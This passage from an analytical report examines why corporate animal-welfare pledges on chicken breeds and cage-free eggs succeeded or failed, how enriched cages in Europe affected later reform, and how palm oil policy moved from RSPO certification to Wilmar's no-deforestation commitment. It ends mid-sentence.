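The departure persuaded some people to give up on voluntary pledges. World Animal Protection, which had helped win pledges from KFC and Nando's, called for a legal ban on fast-growing breeds. George Eustice, a former environment secretary, said tougher legislation was now the only viable option.

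### Why eggs were a poor guide to chickens

The Humane League UK admitted that it had been too optimistic about how quickly companies would change breeds. It said it should have been more cautious about using its egg campaign as a template, and that pledges are fragile when the public does not know or care enough about them. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates give five reasons why the chicken campaign proved harder than the egg campaign.

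First, fewer people know about fast-growing breeds than about cages, and the problem takes longer to explain. Campaigners had been talking about caged hens since the 1960s, while the campaign for meat chickens had no such history to build on. Since 2004, European law has required egg boxes to show how the hens were kept, but shoppers can rarely tell from a label how a meat chicken lived.

The fourth reason is that progress is harder to check. A company can report on cages with one number, but the BCC has six parts, and enrichment alone has four subdivisions. Some companies discovered they did not know where their chicken came from. The Humane League UK now thinks it should have started checking progress much earlier. Finally, the chicken industry has about three times the egg industry's budget and a powerful trade body, the British Poultry Council.

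A survey of 754 people that the group ran in January 2026 supports the point about awareness. In it, 83 per cent said chicken welfare mattered when they shopped, but only 37 per cent said they knew about fast-growing chickens. Some 30 per cent claimed to avoid buying them, but that fell to 17 per cent once the researchers excluded people who had just said they were unaware of them. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates suspect that even 17 per cent is too high.

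The five reasons leave out the cost of changing breeds and the shortage of birds, which dominate the companies' account. A company keeps a pledge when breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. The Humane League UK attributes the failure to the weak consequences of breaking the pledge, while the companies point to the expense of keeping it. Both explanations are probably right, but they call for different remedies. More public awareness, which the group has now made a priority, would increase the damage to a company that breaks its word but would do nothing directly about the lack of sheds.

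A first win can also make campaigners overconfident. The egg campaign gave them money and experience, but it led them to expect that companies would keep the next pledge as readily as the last. They therefore delayed checks that might have shown them sooner how little companies were doing to change breeds.

### Norway and Denmark

Breed change has gone further in parts of Scandinavia. The Norwegian producer Norsk Kylling met every part of the BCC in 2022, four years before the deadline, and the supermarket chain REMA 1000 has since done the same in Norway.

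The evidence for Denmark is thinner. Campaigners describe their work there as a success, but ChickenTrack found that KFC in Denmark was among the companies less than 20 per cent of the way to meeting the standards on each of breed, space, light and enrichment.

A catchy name probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because British campaigners have one too and British companies have still moved less. A reader of Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates reported that Toby Schiønning of Anima International, a group that campaigns in both countries, credits the word "turbochickens" with much of its success. A member of The Humane League UK's team replied that the British name, "Frankenchicken", had proved highly memorable in tests and had reached the press and even Parliament.

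A more likely explanation for Norway is that a producer made the promise. Norsk Kylling committed its entire output, so it could switch to slower-growing birds without waiting for customers to ask, and those customers did not have to search for a supplier. According to Compassion in World Farming, the large producers 2 Sisters, LDC and Plukon promised BCC chicken only to customers who requested it. Buyers therefore had to act first, and in Britain too few did. The evidence from one producer and one supermarket chain is not conclusive, but it suggests that campaigners may do better to seek a costly change from the companies that control supply.

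### Bundling cheap demands with a costly one

Most of the companies that left had done some of what they promised. Nando's says it met four of the BCC's six parts and was very close on space. Burrows describes KFC's progress on space, light and enrichment in *KFC's Better Chicken Commitment bites the dust*. Poultry News reports that KFC had already said it would keep giving birds more space while using conventional breeds. So companies broadly kept the cheaper parts of the pledge and dropped the costly one, the change of breed.

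It is not certain that space is the cheaper part, because nobody has published how much each part contributes to the 15 per cent, and extra space is expensive too. Supermarkets may have made it affordable for restaurants. Once these companies, the biggest buyers of British chicken, wanted 30 kilograms per square metre, farmers converted their sheds, and birds kept at that density became easier for everyone else to buy. No similar shift happened with breed. The cost of a demand to one company therefore depends partly on how many others have already met it.

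Campaigners had good reasons to put everything into one pledge. They believe the other improvements achieve little without a change of breed, and a single agreed standard stopped companies from playing one group's demands off against another's. But campaigners then had to decide how to treat a company that kept only part of its pledge.

Suppose that switching to a slower-growing breed costs a company 30, the other parts of the pledge together cost 8, and campaigners can threaten it with a loss of 10. If campaigners treat anything short of the full pledge as a failure, the company will suffer the same loss whether it makes the cheap changes or none, so it has no reason to make any. If they give it credit for each part, it will make the cheap changes and stop there. ChickenTrack encourages companies to report on each part separately, because most move faster on some parts than on others. Separate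 reporting is a sensible way to measure progress, but it also allowed Nando's to present four out of six parts as an achievement.

The large British supermarkets that never signed offer some evidence on whether campaigners would have done better to ask for each change separately. These supermarkets have invested in chicken welfare, and Sainsbury's led the way on space, but they have not moved to slower-growing breeds in large numbers. Signing a pledge that included breed seems to have made little difference to whether a typical company changed breeds. The exceptions are companies such as Waitrose and M&S, whose customers were already willing to pay. The comparison is imperfect because the supermarkets that never signed might have done less on space if campaigners had not been demanding breed change from everyone at the same time.

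The single deadline also let a company work through the easy parts for years and leave breed until last without breaking any promise. By the 2025 edition of ChickenTrack, only 12 companies had published a plan for reaching full compliance. If breed had had its own deadlines, starting with a small share due early, campaigners would have seen by about 2020 which companies were serious.

Bundling also put the cheaper gains at risk. When the eight companies left over breed, they also dropped their promises on space, light, outside audits and public reporting. If each promise had been separate, they could have dropped the one on breed and remained bound by the rest. Many say they will keep the improvements they have made, but doing so is now voluntary, and extra space is among the easiest to reverse.

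## What early wins did for the animal-welfare movement

### How one pledge led to others

The campaign on meat chickens disappointed the groups that ran it, but without their wins on eggs they could hardly have attempted it.

In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League visited the headquarters of Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers. According to Open Philanthropy, he told the company that if it refused to give up eggs from caged hens, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at its offices and shops, and advertisements would tie its name to animal cruelty. Ross represented the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition The Humane League had founded that year. L214, a respected French member group, joined the negotiations, which suggested to Carrefour that the alliance could mount a serious campaign in France. The two sides could not agree on a deadline that day, but Carrefour accepted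 the demand within a few months, and the other leading French retailers soon followed.

The alliance uses each pledge to win more. In Turkey, a member group won a pledge from the supermarket chain CarrefourSA with help from Carrefour's French offices. In Latvia, after the grocer Maxima finished switching to cage-free eggs, campaigners cited its example until its competitor Lidl strengthened a partial commitment.

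The Latvian case comes from The Humane League's *WHAT THE OPEN WING ALLIANCE MADE POSSIBLE IN 2025*, which also reports that the Open Wing Alliance's member groups had more than 525 staff working on cage-free eggs and meat chickens. In 2025 the alliance gave $2.1 million to 36 organisations, paired 25 experienced campaigners with 27 newer ones, and taught groups in Latin America and Asia to identify the local companies that use the most eggs.

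Results also attracted donors. According to a 2019 estimate, each dollar spent on corporate campaigns between 2015 and 2018 would improve 9 to 120 years of chicken life. EA Forum's *Corporate animal welfare campaigns* credits such figures with drawing in effective altruists, who try to give where money does the most good. Between 2019 and September 2021, these campaigns received nearly 60 per cent of the disclosed donations from that community's major animal-welfare donors. Most of the pledges were not yet due, so the donors were partly betting that companies would keep them.

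Coefficient Giving reports that new philanthropic funding in the early 2000s allowed groups to professionalise well before the big wins of 2015. Funding probably contributed to wins as well as resulting from them.

The alliance has grown at a steady pace. Ethical Marketing News' *88% of corporate cage-free commitments have been fulfilled*, from about 2022, reports 80 member groups in 63 countries and over 2,300 cage-free commitments. The Open Wing Alliance (2023) counted almost 2,500 the next year. By May 2024 the Open Wing Alliance (2024) had 95 groups in 75 countries and nearly 2,600 commitments. Membership reached 96 in mid-2025 but had dropped to 84 by January 2026, when the Open Wing Alliance (2026) counted over 3,000 commitments of all kinds. The following month it said more than 2,800 companies had promised to go cage-free. The total has therefore risen by perhaps 100 to 200 a year,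 even as the alliance has trained more campaigners. Amanda Hungerford, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals, expected progress to become more expensive because few companies as large as Carrefour are left.

Much of this capacity was also useful in campaigns for meat chickens, on which the alliance had won over 600 commitments by 2024. But Ross and a colleague told Open Philanthropy that activists had hoped the earlier work on eggs would speed up progress on meat chickens more than it has. Campaigners could reuse their staff, donors and contacts, but slower-growing birds were still expensive and scarce.

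### Why most companies signed without a public campaign

Ross says companies make the vast majority of their commitments in negotiation, before any public campaign begins. An EA Forum post reaches the same conclusion using records from Chicken Watch, a website that tracks pledges.

The cost rule would predict this for campaigners with a strong reputation. A company that believes campaigners will carry out a threat has no reason to hold out until they do, so a group that has won a few hard fights can collect many more pledges just by meeting with companies. When the Asian restaurant company Toridoll ignored a request for a meeting, the alliance launched a campaign. Toridoll soon returned to negotiate a timeline, and other companies could see that ignoring the alliance would lead to a campaign.

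Still, "won by dialogue" covers very different cases. Carrefour signed without a public campaign, but only after Ross had described one in detail. In Turkey, campaigners won some early pledges with a few emails and one or two conversations. Those companies may have heard of the alliance, or they may have expected the promise to cost them little. If low cost explains most of the easy wins, those wins are weak evidence of whether a reputation would help with a costly demand.

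It is also uncertain how many pledges campaigners caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* describes a 2018 attempt by Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, to find out. Many companies had announced pledges just after a campaign targeted them, some had done so jointly with advocacy groups, and pledges had stopped when campaigning paused. This evidence is persuasive, but Faunalytics points out that it rests on case studies. Proper measurement would need a shared record of which companies campaigners approached, when and how, including the ones that refused.

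### The cost of keeping old promises alive

Campaigners' reputation loses its value if companies can break their word without consequences, so campaigners have to police every pledge they win. Unilever promised in 2018 to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide. According to the Open Wing Alliance (2026), it quietly removed the global pledge from its website in late 2025 and kept only the commitment for Europe and North America, where it reports having finished the switch. The alliance is now campaigning to restore the global pledge it had already won. In *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, The Humane League accuses five more brands, including Aldi Süd and Wyndham Hotels, of backing out. Some have deleted their deadlines, and others have stopped reporting progress.

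Quiet retreats from pledges are difficult for campaigners because someone has to notice them. The alliance's members have about 525 staff for 2,800 companies, or roughly one employee for every five companies, and the same staff also seek new pledges and work on meat chickens.

Reputation can also make enforcement cheaper. The German retailer REWE reinstated its cage-free commitment eleven days after the alliance named it in a report, and said it was 83 per cent of the way to meeting it. The hotel chain Best Western, by contrast, took years of pressure before reporting in 2025 that about 70 per cent of its eggs were cage-free. The alliance has also begun pressing many companies at once instead of running one or two expensive campaigns, and six companies have responded by updating their policies, publishing timelines or restarting stalled plans.

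Companies have also learned from a decade of campaigns, as the founders of the Sustainable Chicken Forum showed by leaving the chicken pledge together.

### Momentum or complacency

Some animal advocates think campaigners should never have sought these pledges. The legal scholar Gary Francione, who wants to abolish the use of animals rather than regulate it, predicts that people who hear about reforms will conclude that farmed animals are now treated well and will object less to farming. He also expects reforms to reinforce the idea that animals are property, whose interests count only when their owners can afford it.

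Reformers reply that people may see a pledge as a sign that their society cares about farmed animals, and so be angrier when they learn how the animals still live. Campaigners also gain contacts in companies and the press that make the next change easier. Sentience Institute adds that reforms raise the cost of farming, so people should buy fewer animal products.

Reformers and abolitionists often mean different things by momentum. A reformer may want the next reform, such as a ban on confining pregnant pigs in crates, while an abolitionist wants fewer people to eat animals at all. A cage-free pledge could help bring about the next reform without reducing the number of people who eat animals.

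*The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) reports an experiment that measured both. It assigned 1,520 Americans at random to read one of three short articles, about companies' cage-free pledges, about the use of battery cages, or about traffic jams. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. Some concerned opposition to animal farming, such as support for banning slaughterhouses, and others concerned support for further welfare reforms. The table gives the difference in average score from the people who read about traffic:

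| Article | Opposition to animal farming | Support for further reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free pledges | 0.14 higher (not statistically significant) | 0.19 higher |
| Battery cages | 0.23 higher | 0.25 higher |

People who read about pledges were less likely than the traffic group to believe that farmed animals are treated well, which counts against Francione's first prediction, that pledges make people complacent. The results did not clearly support his second prediction either, though one comparison came close to significance.

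The result for further reforms matters most to a campaigner planning the next demand, and it suggests that news of one win increases support for more. But the effect is small and only just reached significance, and the researchers had not specified that test in advance. Readers of the battery-cage article were at least as supportive as those who read about a win, so news of a win may help mainly by reminding people of the problem. A "cage-free" label on an egg box gives shoppers no such reminder, and the experiment cannot rule out that labels reassure people in a way that articles do not.

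The evidence on diets is mixed. In an online study by the campaign group Mercy For Animals, people who read about welfare reforms were more likely to say they would eat fewer animal products. The 2022 experiment found no significant difference in people's plans for the next month, perhaps because its articles were more neutral. Purchases are better evidence than stated intentions. Before Californians voted on a ban on battery cages in 2008, press coverage of the proposal apparently led shoppers in San Francisco and Oakland to buy more cage-free and organic eggs and fewer of other kinds. That shift would encourage reformers, but total egg purchases did not fall, which would disappoint abolitionists.

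Other evidence is easy to overinterpret. Only 3 of 1,617 social media comments on companies' welfare announcements said that the reforms were enough, but people who have stopped worrying about hens are unlikely to comment. In a 2017 poll, 75 per cent of American adults said the animal products they bought usually came from animals treated humanely, although fewer than 1 per cent of the country's farmed animals live outside factory farms. This shows widespread misunderstanding, but not that reforms caused it. The same limitation applies to *POLL* (2026), in which the animal-rights group PETA reports that most Americans do not know what "cage-free" means.

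On the public's reaction, then, the fear of complacency has little support, though the evidence for momentum is also weak.

The dispute has since shifted to funding. In Beyond Cage Free's open letter *An action plan for a plant based future* (September 2026), PETA, Animal Save Movement and other groups urge effective altruists and newly rich AI workers to stop funding welfare reforms and fund plant-based campaigns instead. They argue that donors should judge success by how many animals are farmed, and that cage-free farming needs more hens to produce the same number of eggs. This objection would hold even if every reform led to another. It depends on whether keeping fewer hens in cages is worse than keeping more hens cage-free, which surveys of public attitudes cannot settle.

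### How other movements fared

In 2021 Sentience Institute compared the farmed-animal movement's methods with those of earlier movements. It drew on its own studies of British antislavery, Fair Trade and the American movements against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights, along with case studies by others on subjects such as children's rights and environmentalism. The researcher scored each movement's success by averaging changes in institutions, individual behaviour, public opinion and acceptance by the institutions it targeted. He also estimated what share of its resources each movement spent on each tactic, then checked whether movements that ranked higher for spending on a tactic also ranked higher for success.

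Movements that relied more on corporate campaigns and negotiations tended to be less successful. The antislavery and children's rights movements were among the most successful and relied little on these tactics, while the anti-abortion and Fair Trade movements relied on them more and achieved less.

Sentience Institute's case studies are weak evidence against corporate campaigns. There were only about ten, three of them on antislavery, and the spending estimates were one researcher's rough impressions. He also tested many tactics, so some correlations could have arisen by chance. More importantly, movements choose tactics to suit their problem. Campaigners who wanted Parliament to abolish slavery had less reason to negotiate with companies than campaigners who wanted shops to stock Fair Trade coffee. Sentience Institute recommended adding other tactics, especially legislation, rather than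 abandoning corporate campaigns. In 2016 the largest American farmed-animal groups spent only 7 per cent of their resources on policy and law.

The individual cases are more useful than the correlation. In several movements, companies were easiest to move when the product made up a small part of their profits, which fits the contrast between eggs and chicken at a fast-food chain. Some early steps also had bad side effects. Fair Trade groups that worked with mainstream companies seem to have ended up with lower certification standards, and lawsuits to improve American prisons may have encouraged the building of more prisons. Yet incremental reforms did not prevent more radical ones later. Sentience Institute advised campaigners to keep making small demands, but never to present them as the solution.

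### Larger demands alongside moderate ones

Groups that demand more, or protest more aggressively, may change how much moderate groups can win. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*. Radicals may help by making a moderate demand look reasonable, or hurt by discrediting the whole cause.

The cost rule suggests that whether radicals help moderates depends largely on which companies the radicals attack. If they target only companies that refuse to go cage-free, they make refusing more expensive and help the moderates. If they attack every company that sells eggs, a company that concedes gets no relief from them. If they accuse companies that advertise cage-free eggs of misleading the public, as PETA does when it calls the label "humane-washing", they reduce the good publicity a company gets for agreeing.

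Animal campaigns offer little evidence on whether hearing a radical message makes people or companies readier to accept a moderate one. In a 2021 study by Espinosa and Treich, messages calling for better welfare and messages calling for abolition both weakened people's justifications for eating meat, but people's later actions showed signs of a backlash against the abolitionist message. The study does not show that the radical message helped the moderate one. A member of the protest group Animal Rebellion, commenting on Sentience Institute's comparison, estimated that the climate protesters of Extinction Rebellion had significantly changed British public opinion for about £500,000. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and his estimate covers public opinion rather than concessions to moderate groups.

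In historical examples, radical demands are often hard to separate from radical tactics. Sentience Institute notes that American campaigners against slavery and for civil rights seem to have benefited from confrontation, while British antislavery campaigners held no public demonstrations until their specific goal had broad support. The Open Wing Alliance combines a moderate demand with the threat of confrontation. The signatories of the September letter make a far larger demand, but they direct it at donors rather than egg buyers. If donors agree, the alliance will have fewer people to enforce the pledges that companies such as Unilever are already withdrawing.

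## Enriched cages in Europe, a test of lock-in

Unilever could withdraw its global egg pledge by editing a web page, but Europe's first law against cages led farmers to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on equipment, much of it an improved type of cage called the enriched cage.

### A larger cage

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) gave egg farmers until 1 January 2012 to stop using barren battery cages. It still allowed *enriched cages*, which are larger and contain a nest, litter and perches. G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*, a Romanian explainer, gives the minimum standards for enriched cages and for barns, where hens move around freely indoors:

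| System | Space per hen | Position in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Barren battery cage | 550 cm² | Banned since 2012 |
| Enriched cage | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² is usable | Legal |
| Barn | About 1,110 cm² (nine hens per square metre) | Legal |

The usable space per hen in an enriched cage is slightly smaller than a sheet of A4 paper (624 cm²). Compassion in World Farming, which had campaigned for the ban, complained in HuffPost UK that the industry had seized on this "big flaw" and that some 60 per cent of Europe's hens were still in cages.

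Farmers were slow to meet even the weaker standard. By January 2008, according to Parltrack, the European Commission had found that producers in most countries had made very little progress towards enriched cages or anything better. In *UK unites to stamp out battery cages*, the British government said it expected 13 countries to miss the deadline, which would leave about 50 million hens in illegal cages. Because so many farmers waited until the last few years before the deadline, their enriched cages were still fairly new when campaigners returned to ask for an end to all cages.

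Farmers who had complied wanted others to comply too. In 2012 the British Egg Industry Council told Just Food that British producers had invested £400 million to meet the standard on time, and called for immediate action against those who had not. In 2026 it cited the same investment as a reason not to ban enriched cages. The first law had given the council a reason to support enforcing that standard and to oppose a stricter one.

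### What the cages cost and how long they last

The £400 million figure comes from the industry. Farmers Weekly's *The poultry industry's response to total cage ban proposals* quotes a lower industry estimate of £250 million to £300 million. It also says the larger cages permanently raised production costs by about 7 per cent.

Nick Allen, the council's chief executive, wrote in Poultry News that farmers installed many of these cages "in good faith" 10 to 15 years ago and expected them to last 20 to 25. Ending their use by 2032, as the British government proposes, would force farmers to scrap working equipment. But the industry also told the government that it takes 10 to 15 years to recover the cost of a cage, according to *Ban the keeping of laying hens, pullets and breeder layers in cages* (2026), an assessment by Defra, Britain's environment and farming department. A cage installed in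 2016 should therefore have paid for itself by 2031 at the latest. Most farmers would lose the profitable years after recovering their costs, and only those who bought cages more recently would still be paying for them.

Defra's figures also show why a farmer with working cages has little reason to switch voluntarily. A barn egg sells for 1.4p more than an enriched-cage egg but costs 1.1p more to produce, so the farmer gains 0.3p per egg. At 266 eggs a year, the average G4Food gives for a commercial hen, that comes to about 80p per hen each year. Converting a cage shed costs £19 per hen, which would take about 24 years to recover, even without interest. Free-range eggs earn 0.7p more profit each than cage eggs, which cuts this to about ten years, but they require land that some cage farms do not have.

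Once the cages wear out, the farmer has to buy new equipment anyway, so the decision depends on how much more a barn costs than new cages. Sunk investment therefore delays a stronger standard most when the equipment is new, and hardly at all when it is due for replacement.

### The promise to end cages

In 2018 Compassion in World Farming and more than 170 other groups launched End the Cage Age, a European citizens' initiative. The European Commission must consider a formal petition of this kind if it gets a million signatures. About 1.4 million people signed, and on 30 June 2021 the Commission announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose banning cages for all the animals named in the petition, including hens, pigs, calves and rabbits.

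The Commission missed that date. It dropped the plan in September 2023, while its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was seeking a second term, according to *Οι πολίτες αποκτούν λόγο και η Κομισιόν υποχρεώσεις* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that cites the *Financial Times*. A draft assessment had estimated that costs would rise by about 15 per cent.

The organisers asked for a new timetable, did not get one, and sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to set one. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the duty to give a timetable lasts as long as the Commission still intends to act. The court did not order the Commission to propose a ban by any particular date. The Commission could end the duty by formally withdrawing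 its promise, though Compassion in World Farming says the Commission has ruled this out in writing.

The Commission was expected to present a proposal for hens on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft. New or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, while existing cage farms would have 12 years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040, 41 years after the directive that allowed them. The draft puts the extra cost at about 0.3 euro cents an egg, a third of which comes from a separate plan to stop hatcheries killing male chicks.

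In 2025, enriched cages held 135.2 million hens, 34.5 per cent of the EU flock. Defra reports that Austria and Luxembourg have banned all cages and that Sweden describes itself as cage-free without a ban. France, Germany, Denmark, Czechia, Slovakia and Slovenia have stopped farmers installing new cages, begun phasing out existing ones, or both. Poland had the most hens in enriched cages in 2023, and Romania has about five million caged hens. The directive set a minimum that governments could exceed, so it did not hold every country to the weaker standard.

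### Britain's plan

The British government has proposed banning new cages from January 2027 and all cages from January 2032. It received about 39,000 responses to its consultation and expected to decide before the end of 2026.

Defra compared four dates for the final ban and estimated the effects of each over 20 years:

| All cages banned from | Cost to business | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
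| 2030 | £110 million | £360 million |
| 2032 | £90 million | £250 million |
| 2034 | £70 million | £155 million |
| 2037 | £55 million | £105 million |

The net benefit is less certain than the costs because it depends on what households said in a survey they would pay for better hen welfare. On these estimates, the earliest ban is best for society, but Defra preferred 2032, partly to give farmers more time to spread their costs and partly because that option would stop new cages sooner. Delay saves businesses money by letting them use their cages for longer and by postponing the higher running costs of barns.

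The industry is fighting the plan. Farmers Weekly's *Egg sector in big push to oppose impending cage ban* reports that the British Egg Industry Council is giving farmers a template letter to send to their MPs. The NFU, the main farmers' union, says every current system can give hens good welfare if farmers manage it properly.

Sunk investment is only one of their objections. FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026) summarises a report by the government's independent Animal Welfare Committee, which warns that imports from cage farms abroad could undercut British eggs. The report also cites an estimate that Britain would need 4 million to 5.9 million more places for hens in barns, and planning rules could make these hard to build. Both problems would exist even if every enriched cage were worn out and no investment in them would be lost.

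### How much the cages held back reform

Hens are due to be the first animals to get a proposal from the EU, but they should have been the last if money sunk in enriched cages were the main reason for its delay. The Commission plans to revise the rules for pigs in 2027 and has set no date for calves, rabbits or ducks. The wider politics of farming, including von der Leyen's campaign, seem to have stopped the whole package in 2023, and reform for hens resumed soonest because so many farmers had already stopped using cages.

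British supermarkets also rejected enriched cages before the equipment wore out. In 2016, only four years after the battery-cage ban, all the major chains promised to stop selling eggs from them by 2025. Defra's *Cage Reform* (2026) reports that the caged share of eggs in the retail sector fell from 41 per cent in 2016 to 21 per cent in 2024.

Cages remain mainly where those promises do not apply. Caged hens laid 38 per cent of the eggs that British food processors used in 2024, and few shoppers know what kind of egg is in a cake. Defra assumes that, without a new law, 55 per cent of the remaining cage production would stay in cages. Having the cages gives farmers a reason to keep using them, but farmers also need buyers for the eggs.

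### The American bill that failed

In 2011 the United States came close to following Europe. The Humane Society of the United States, then the country's largest animal-welfare group, had been fighting the United Egg Producers, the main industry body, over state laws on cages. The two sides agreed to ask Congress for a national law that would replace barren cages with enriched ones over 15 years or more. The bill would also have stopped states from setting different standards for hens' space and fittings.

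Cattle and pig farmers opposed the bill because they feared Congress would regulate their animals next. Some animal groups also opposed it because it would have written cages into federal law. Congress never passed the bill, and the agreement lapsed in 2014. The large wave of cage-free pledges began in early 2015.

The timing suggests that the bill's failure helped. If it had passed in 2012, American farmers would have spent the next few years installing enriched cages designed to last into the 2030s. When campaigners asked a restaurant chain to go cage-free, it could also have replied that it already met a national standard the Humane Society had endorsed.

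Yet British supermarkets made the same kind of pledge when enriched cages were already the legal minimum, so American companies might have done so too under a similar law. The change was fast in both countries partly because a few large chains could shift much of the market. But large chains already dominated American groceries and fast food in 2011, so their dominance does not explain why the American pledges began in 2015.

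State laws are the strongest reason to think the failure mattered. Voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and in California in 2018 approved stricter standards than the federal bill would have required, and other states have passed cage-free laws too. If the bill had passed, its ban on different state standards would probably have blocked these laws. That would also have been lock-in, but caused by a clause in the bill rather than by the equipment.

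The caged share of hens has fallen by about two-fifths in the United States since the end of 2015, and by about as much in Europe over the course of the campaigns. The comparison is rough, because the periods may not match and bird flu killed many caged American hens. But if enriched cages had strongly locked in the weaker standard, Europe should have made noticeably less progress than the United States.

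The bill's failure may have helped some hens out of cages sooner, but it left the others with less protection than European law guarantees. About 163 million American hens were still in cages in July 2026, and no federal law requires those cages to have a perch or a nest.

### When a first standard gets in the way

The European case suggests that lock-in is most likely when the first standard makes companies buy long-lived equipment that the second would force them to scrap. The risk is smaller if they can reuse most of it. Converting a cage shed costs £19 per hen, compared with about £42 for a new barn or free-range shed, because the farmer can keep the building and replace only what is inside. Lower stocking density for meat chickens carries even less risk, since a farmer who later switches to slower-growing birds still benefits from the extra space.

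Governments can also reduce the obstacle by paying part of the cost. England already offers grants for cage-free housing, and the Commission is considering cheaper access to loans for farmers who convert, according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește schimbări importante pentru agricultori. Cum va face față România?*. This support makes the stronger standard easier to win, but taxpayers pay some of the cost of the earlier compromise.

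A cage installed in 2012 would be 28 years old by 2040, beyond even the industry's estimate of its working life. The leaked 12-year transition therefore gives the owners of the oldest cages more time than sunk investment alone can justify. A cage installed in 2026, however, could last into the late 2040s. Since the Commission missed its own deadline in 2023, farmers in countries without a national ban have been free to install more cages.

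Campaigners who accept a compromise of this kind can limit the damage by asking from the start for a date after which nobody may install the weaker equipment. A date many years away costs companies little, and once it passes, they cannot replace worn-out equipment with the same kind. The 1999 directive set no such date for enriched cages.

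## Palm oil, from certification to no-deforestation policies

Palm oil companies also accepted a weak standard before a strong one, but they had invested less in meeting the weak standard than Europe's egg farmers had in enriched cages. The strong standard mainly restricts where companies may plant in future, so they do not have to dig up existing plantations.

Palm oil goes into more than half of supermarket products, from instant noodles to laundry detergent, and Indonesia and Malaysia produce over 85 per cent of it. According to Trase, a project that traces farm products from plantation to buyer, oil palm accounts for about 3 million hectares, or a third, of the old-growth forest Indonesia has lost in 20 years.

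### What certification required

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a voluntary body that certifies palm oil, began in April 2004. Khor's *How the deal was done* calls it the "first wave" of policy-making by campaign groups in the industry, led by the conservation group WWF. Growers, traders, manufacturers and campaigners wrote its rules by consensus.

Large buyers and investors supported RSPO. In 2010 Unilever, the biggest user of palm oil, set a goal of buying only certified oil, and all the major British supermarkets came to rely on RSPO. From 2011 a group run by PRI, an investor network, asked big brands to join RSPO and asked existing members when they would switch to certified oil. Many members could not name a date because too little certified oil was on the market.

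RSPO's early rules barred growers from planting on primary forest or on land of "high conservation value", meaning land that matters for rare wildlife or local people. Growers also needed the consent of local communities and had to admit outside auditors. But they could still clear secondary forest, which has grown back after logging, unless it had high conservation value. The rules discouraged large plantings on peat without banning them, even though drained peat catches fire and releases huge amounts of greenhouse gas. A trader could also certify its own plantations while buying most of its oil from uncertified suppliers.

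*It's the 20th anniversary of palm oil watchdog RSPO*, by the environmental crime investigators EIA, describes another weakness. A company can clear forest, join RSPO later, compensate for the loss and receive a certificate. One Indonesian company cleared more than 26,000 hectares for palm oil and received certification in 2021.

### Greenpeace against Nestlé

In March 2010 Greenpeace launched a campaign against Nestlé for buying from Golden Agri-Resources, a large Indonesian producer. Nestlé adopted a "no deforestation" policy within about two months of the launch. According to Greenpeace's *Giant Indonesian palm oil company announces plan halt forest destruction* (2011), Nestlé, Kraft and Mars dropped their contracts with the producer. In September Burger King also dropped Golden Agri, and the RSPO criticised the producer. Golden Agri agreed to a forest conservation plan in February 2011.

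Golden Agri then had to decide what counted as forest. With Greenpeace and The Forest Trust, a non-profit that advises companies, it tested a limit of 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Khor explains that oil palms hold about that much on average over their lifetime, so clearing land that holds 100 tonnes per hectare causes a net loss of about 65 tonnes. The Forest Trust later said that 35 was not a fixed ceiling. Still, specialists told Khor that rules of this kind could cut the plantable area of a site to half or less, which made them a costly constraint for growers that accepted them.

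The Consumer Goods Forum, which represents more than 400 companies, made an easier commitment. In 2010 its board pledged to reach zero net deforestation in members' supply chains by 2020, according to *A Big Deal for Tropical Forests* (2013), an analysis by the think tank CGD. Because the target was net, new trees in one place could make up for forest lost in another, and companies had ten years to meet it. Still, the pledge gave manufacturers a reason to question their suppliers.

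### How Wilmar came to sign

Wilmar, a trader based in Singapore, was the largest of those suppliers. Greenpeace's *Palm Oil Giant Wilmar Makes Major Commitment to End Forest Destruction* (2013) put its share of the world trade at more than a third, while Norad's *Wilmar, Asian company controlling 45 percent of global palm oil trade* put it at 45 per cent. Other companies supplied about 90 per cent of the palm oil entering its refineries.

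In June 2013, thick smoke from Indonesian forest fires covered Singapore. Glenn Hurowitz, an American campaigner, blamed Wilmar on television, and the wife of its chief executive, Kuok Khoon Hong, asked him what was going on. Grist's *48 hours that changed the future of rainforests* uses interviews with several participants, though not Kuok, to reconstruct what followed.

Jeremy Goon, Wilmar's head of sustainability, says Kuok had made up his mind by July or August. But Kuok wanted the whole industry to move together, so Wilmar and Unilever spent the autumn trying to persuade RSPO's members to adopt a joint policy. At least three companies refused. In October Greenpeace published a report attacking Wilmar and broke into one of its plantations. The head of Kellogg's, which had just announced a joint venture with Wilmar, asked Kuok to remove deforestation from his supply chain.

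On 4 December Kuok said he would sign if Unilever joined him. Unilever had been urging him not to break ranks. The next day Unilever's head of procurement offered a compromise: a large contract, conditional on Wilmar adopting the policy. Kuok agreed that day, and Wilmar went back to its own stricter draft in place of the version other companies had weakened.

The participants disagree about what persuaded Kuok. Hurowitz had sent him a picture of protesters outside Kellogg's headquarters and warned that every customer's offices would soon face the same protests. Hurowitz thinks this mattered, but Goon says it had very little to do with the decision. Both have a reason to prefer their version, since campaigners want credit and Kuok did not want to seem to be giving in. In terms of the cost rule, the haze and the protests threatened harm, and Unilever's contract provided a reward.

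Investors seem to have mattered less. PRI's group first approached growers and traders in 2014, after Wilmar had signed. Lenders had acted earlier, in 2009, when the World Bank suspended loans to the entire palm oil industry because Wilmar had cleared land without the consent of local communities.

Wilmar called its policy "No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation", or NDPE. It differed from RSPO's rules at the time in both content and reach:

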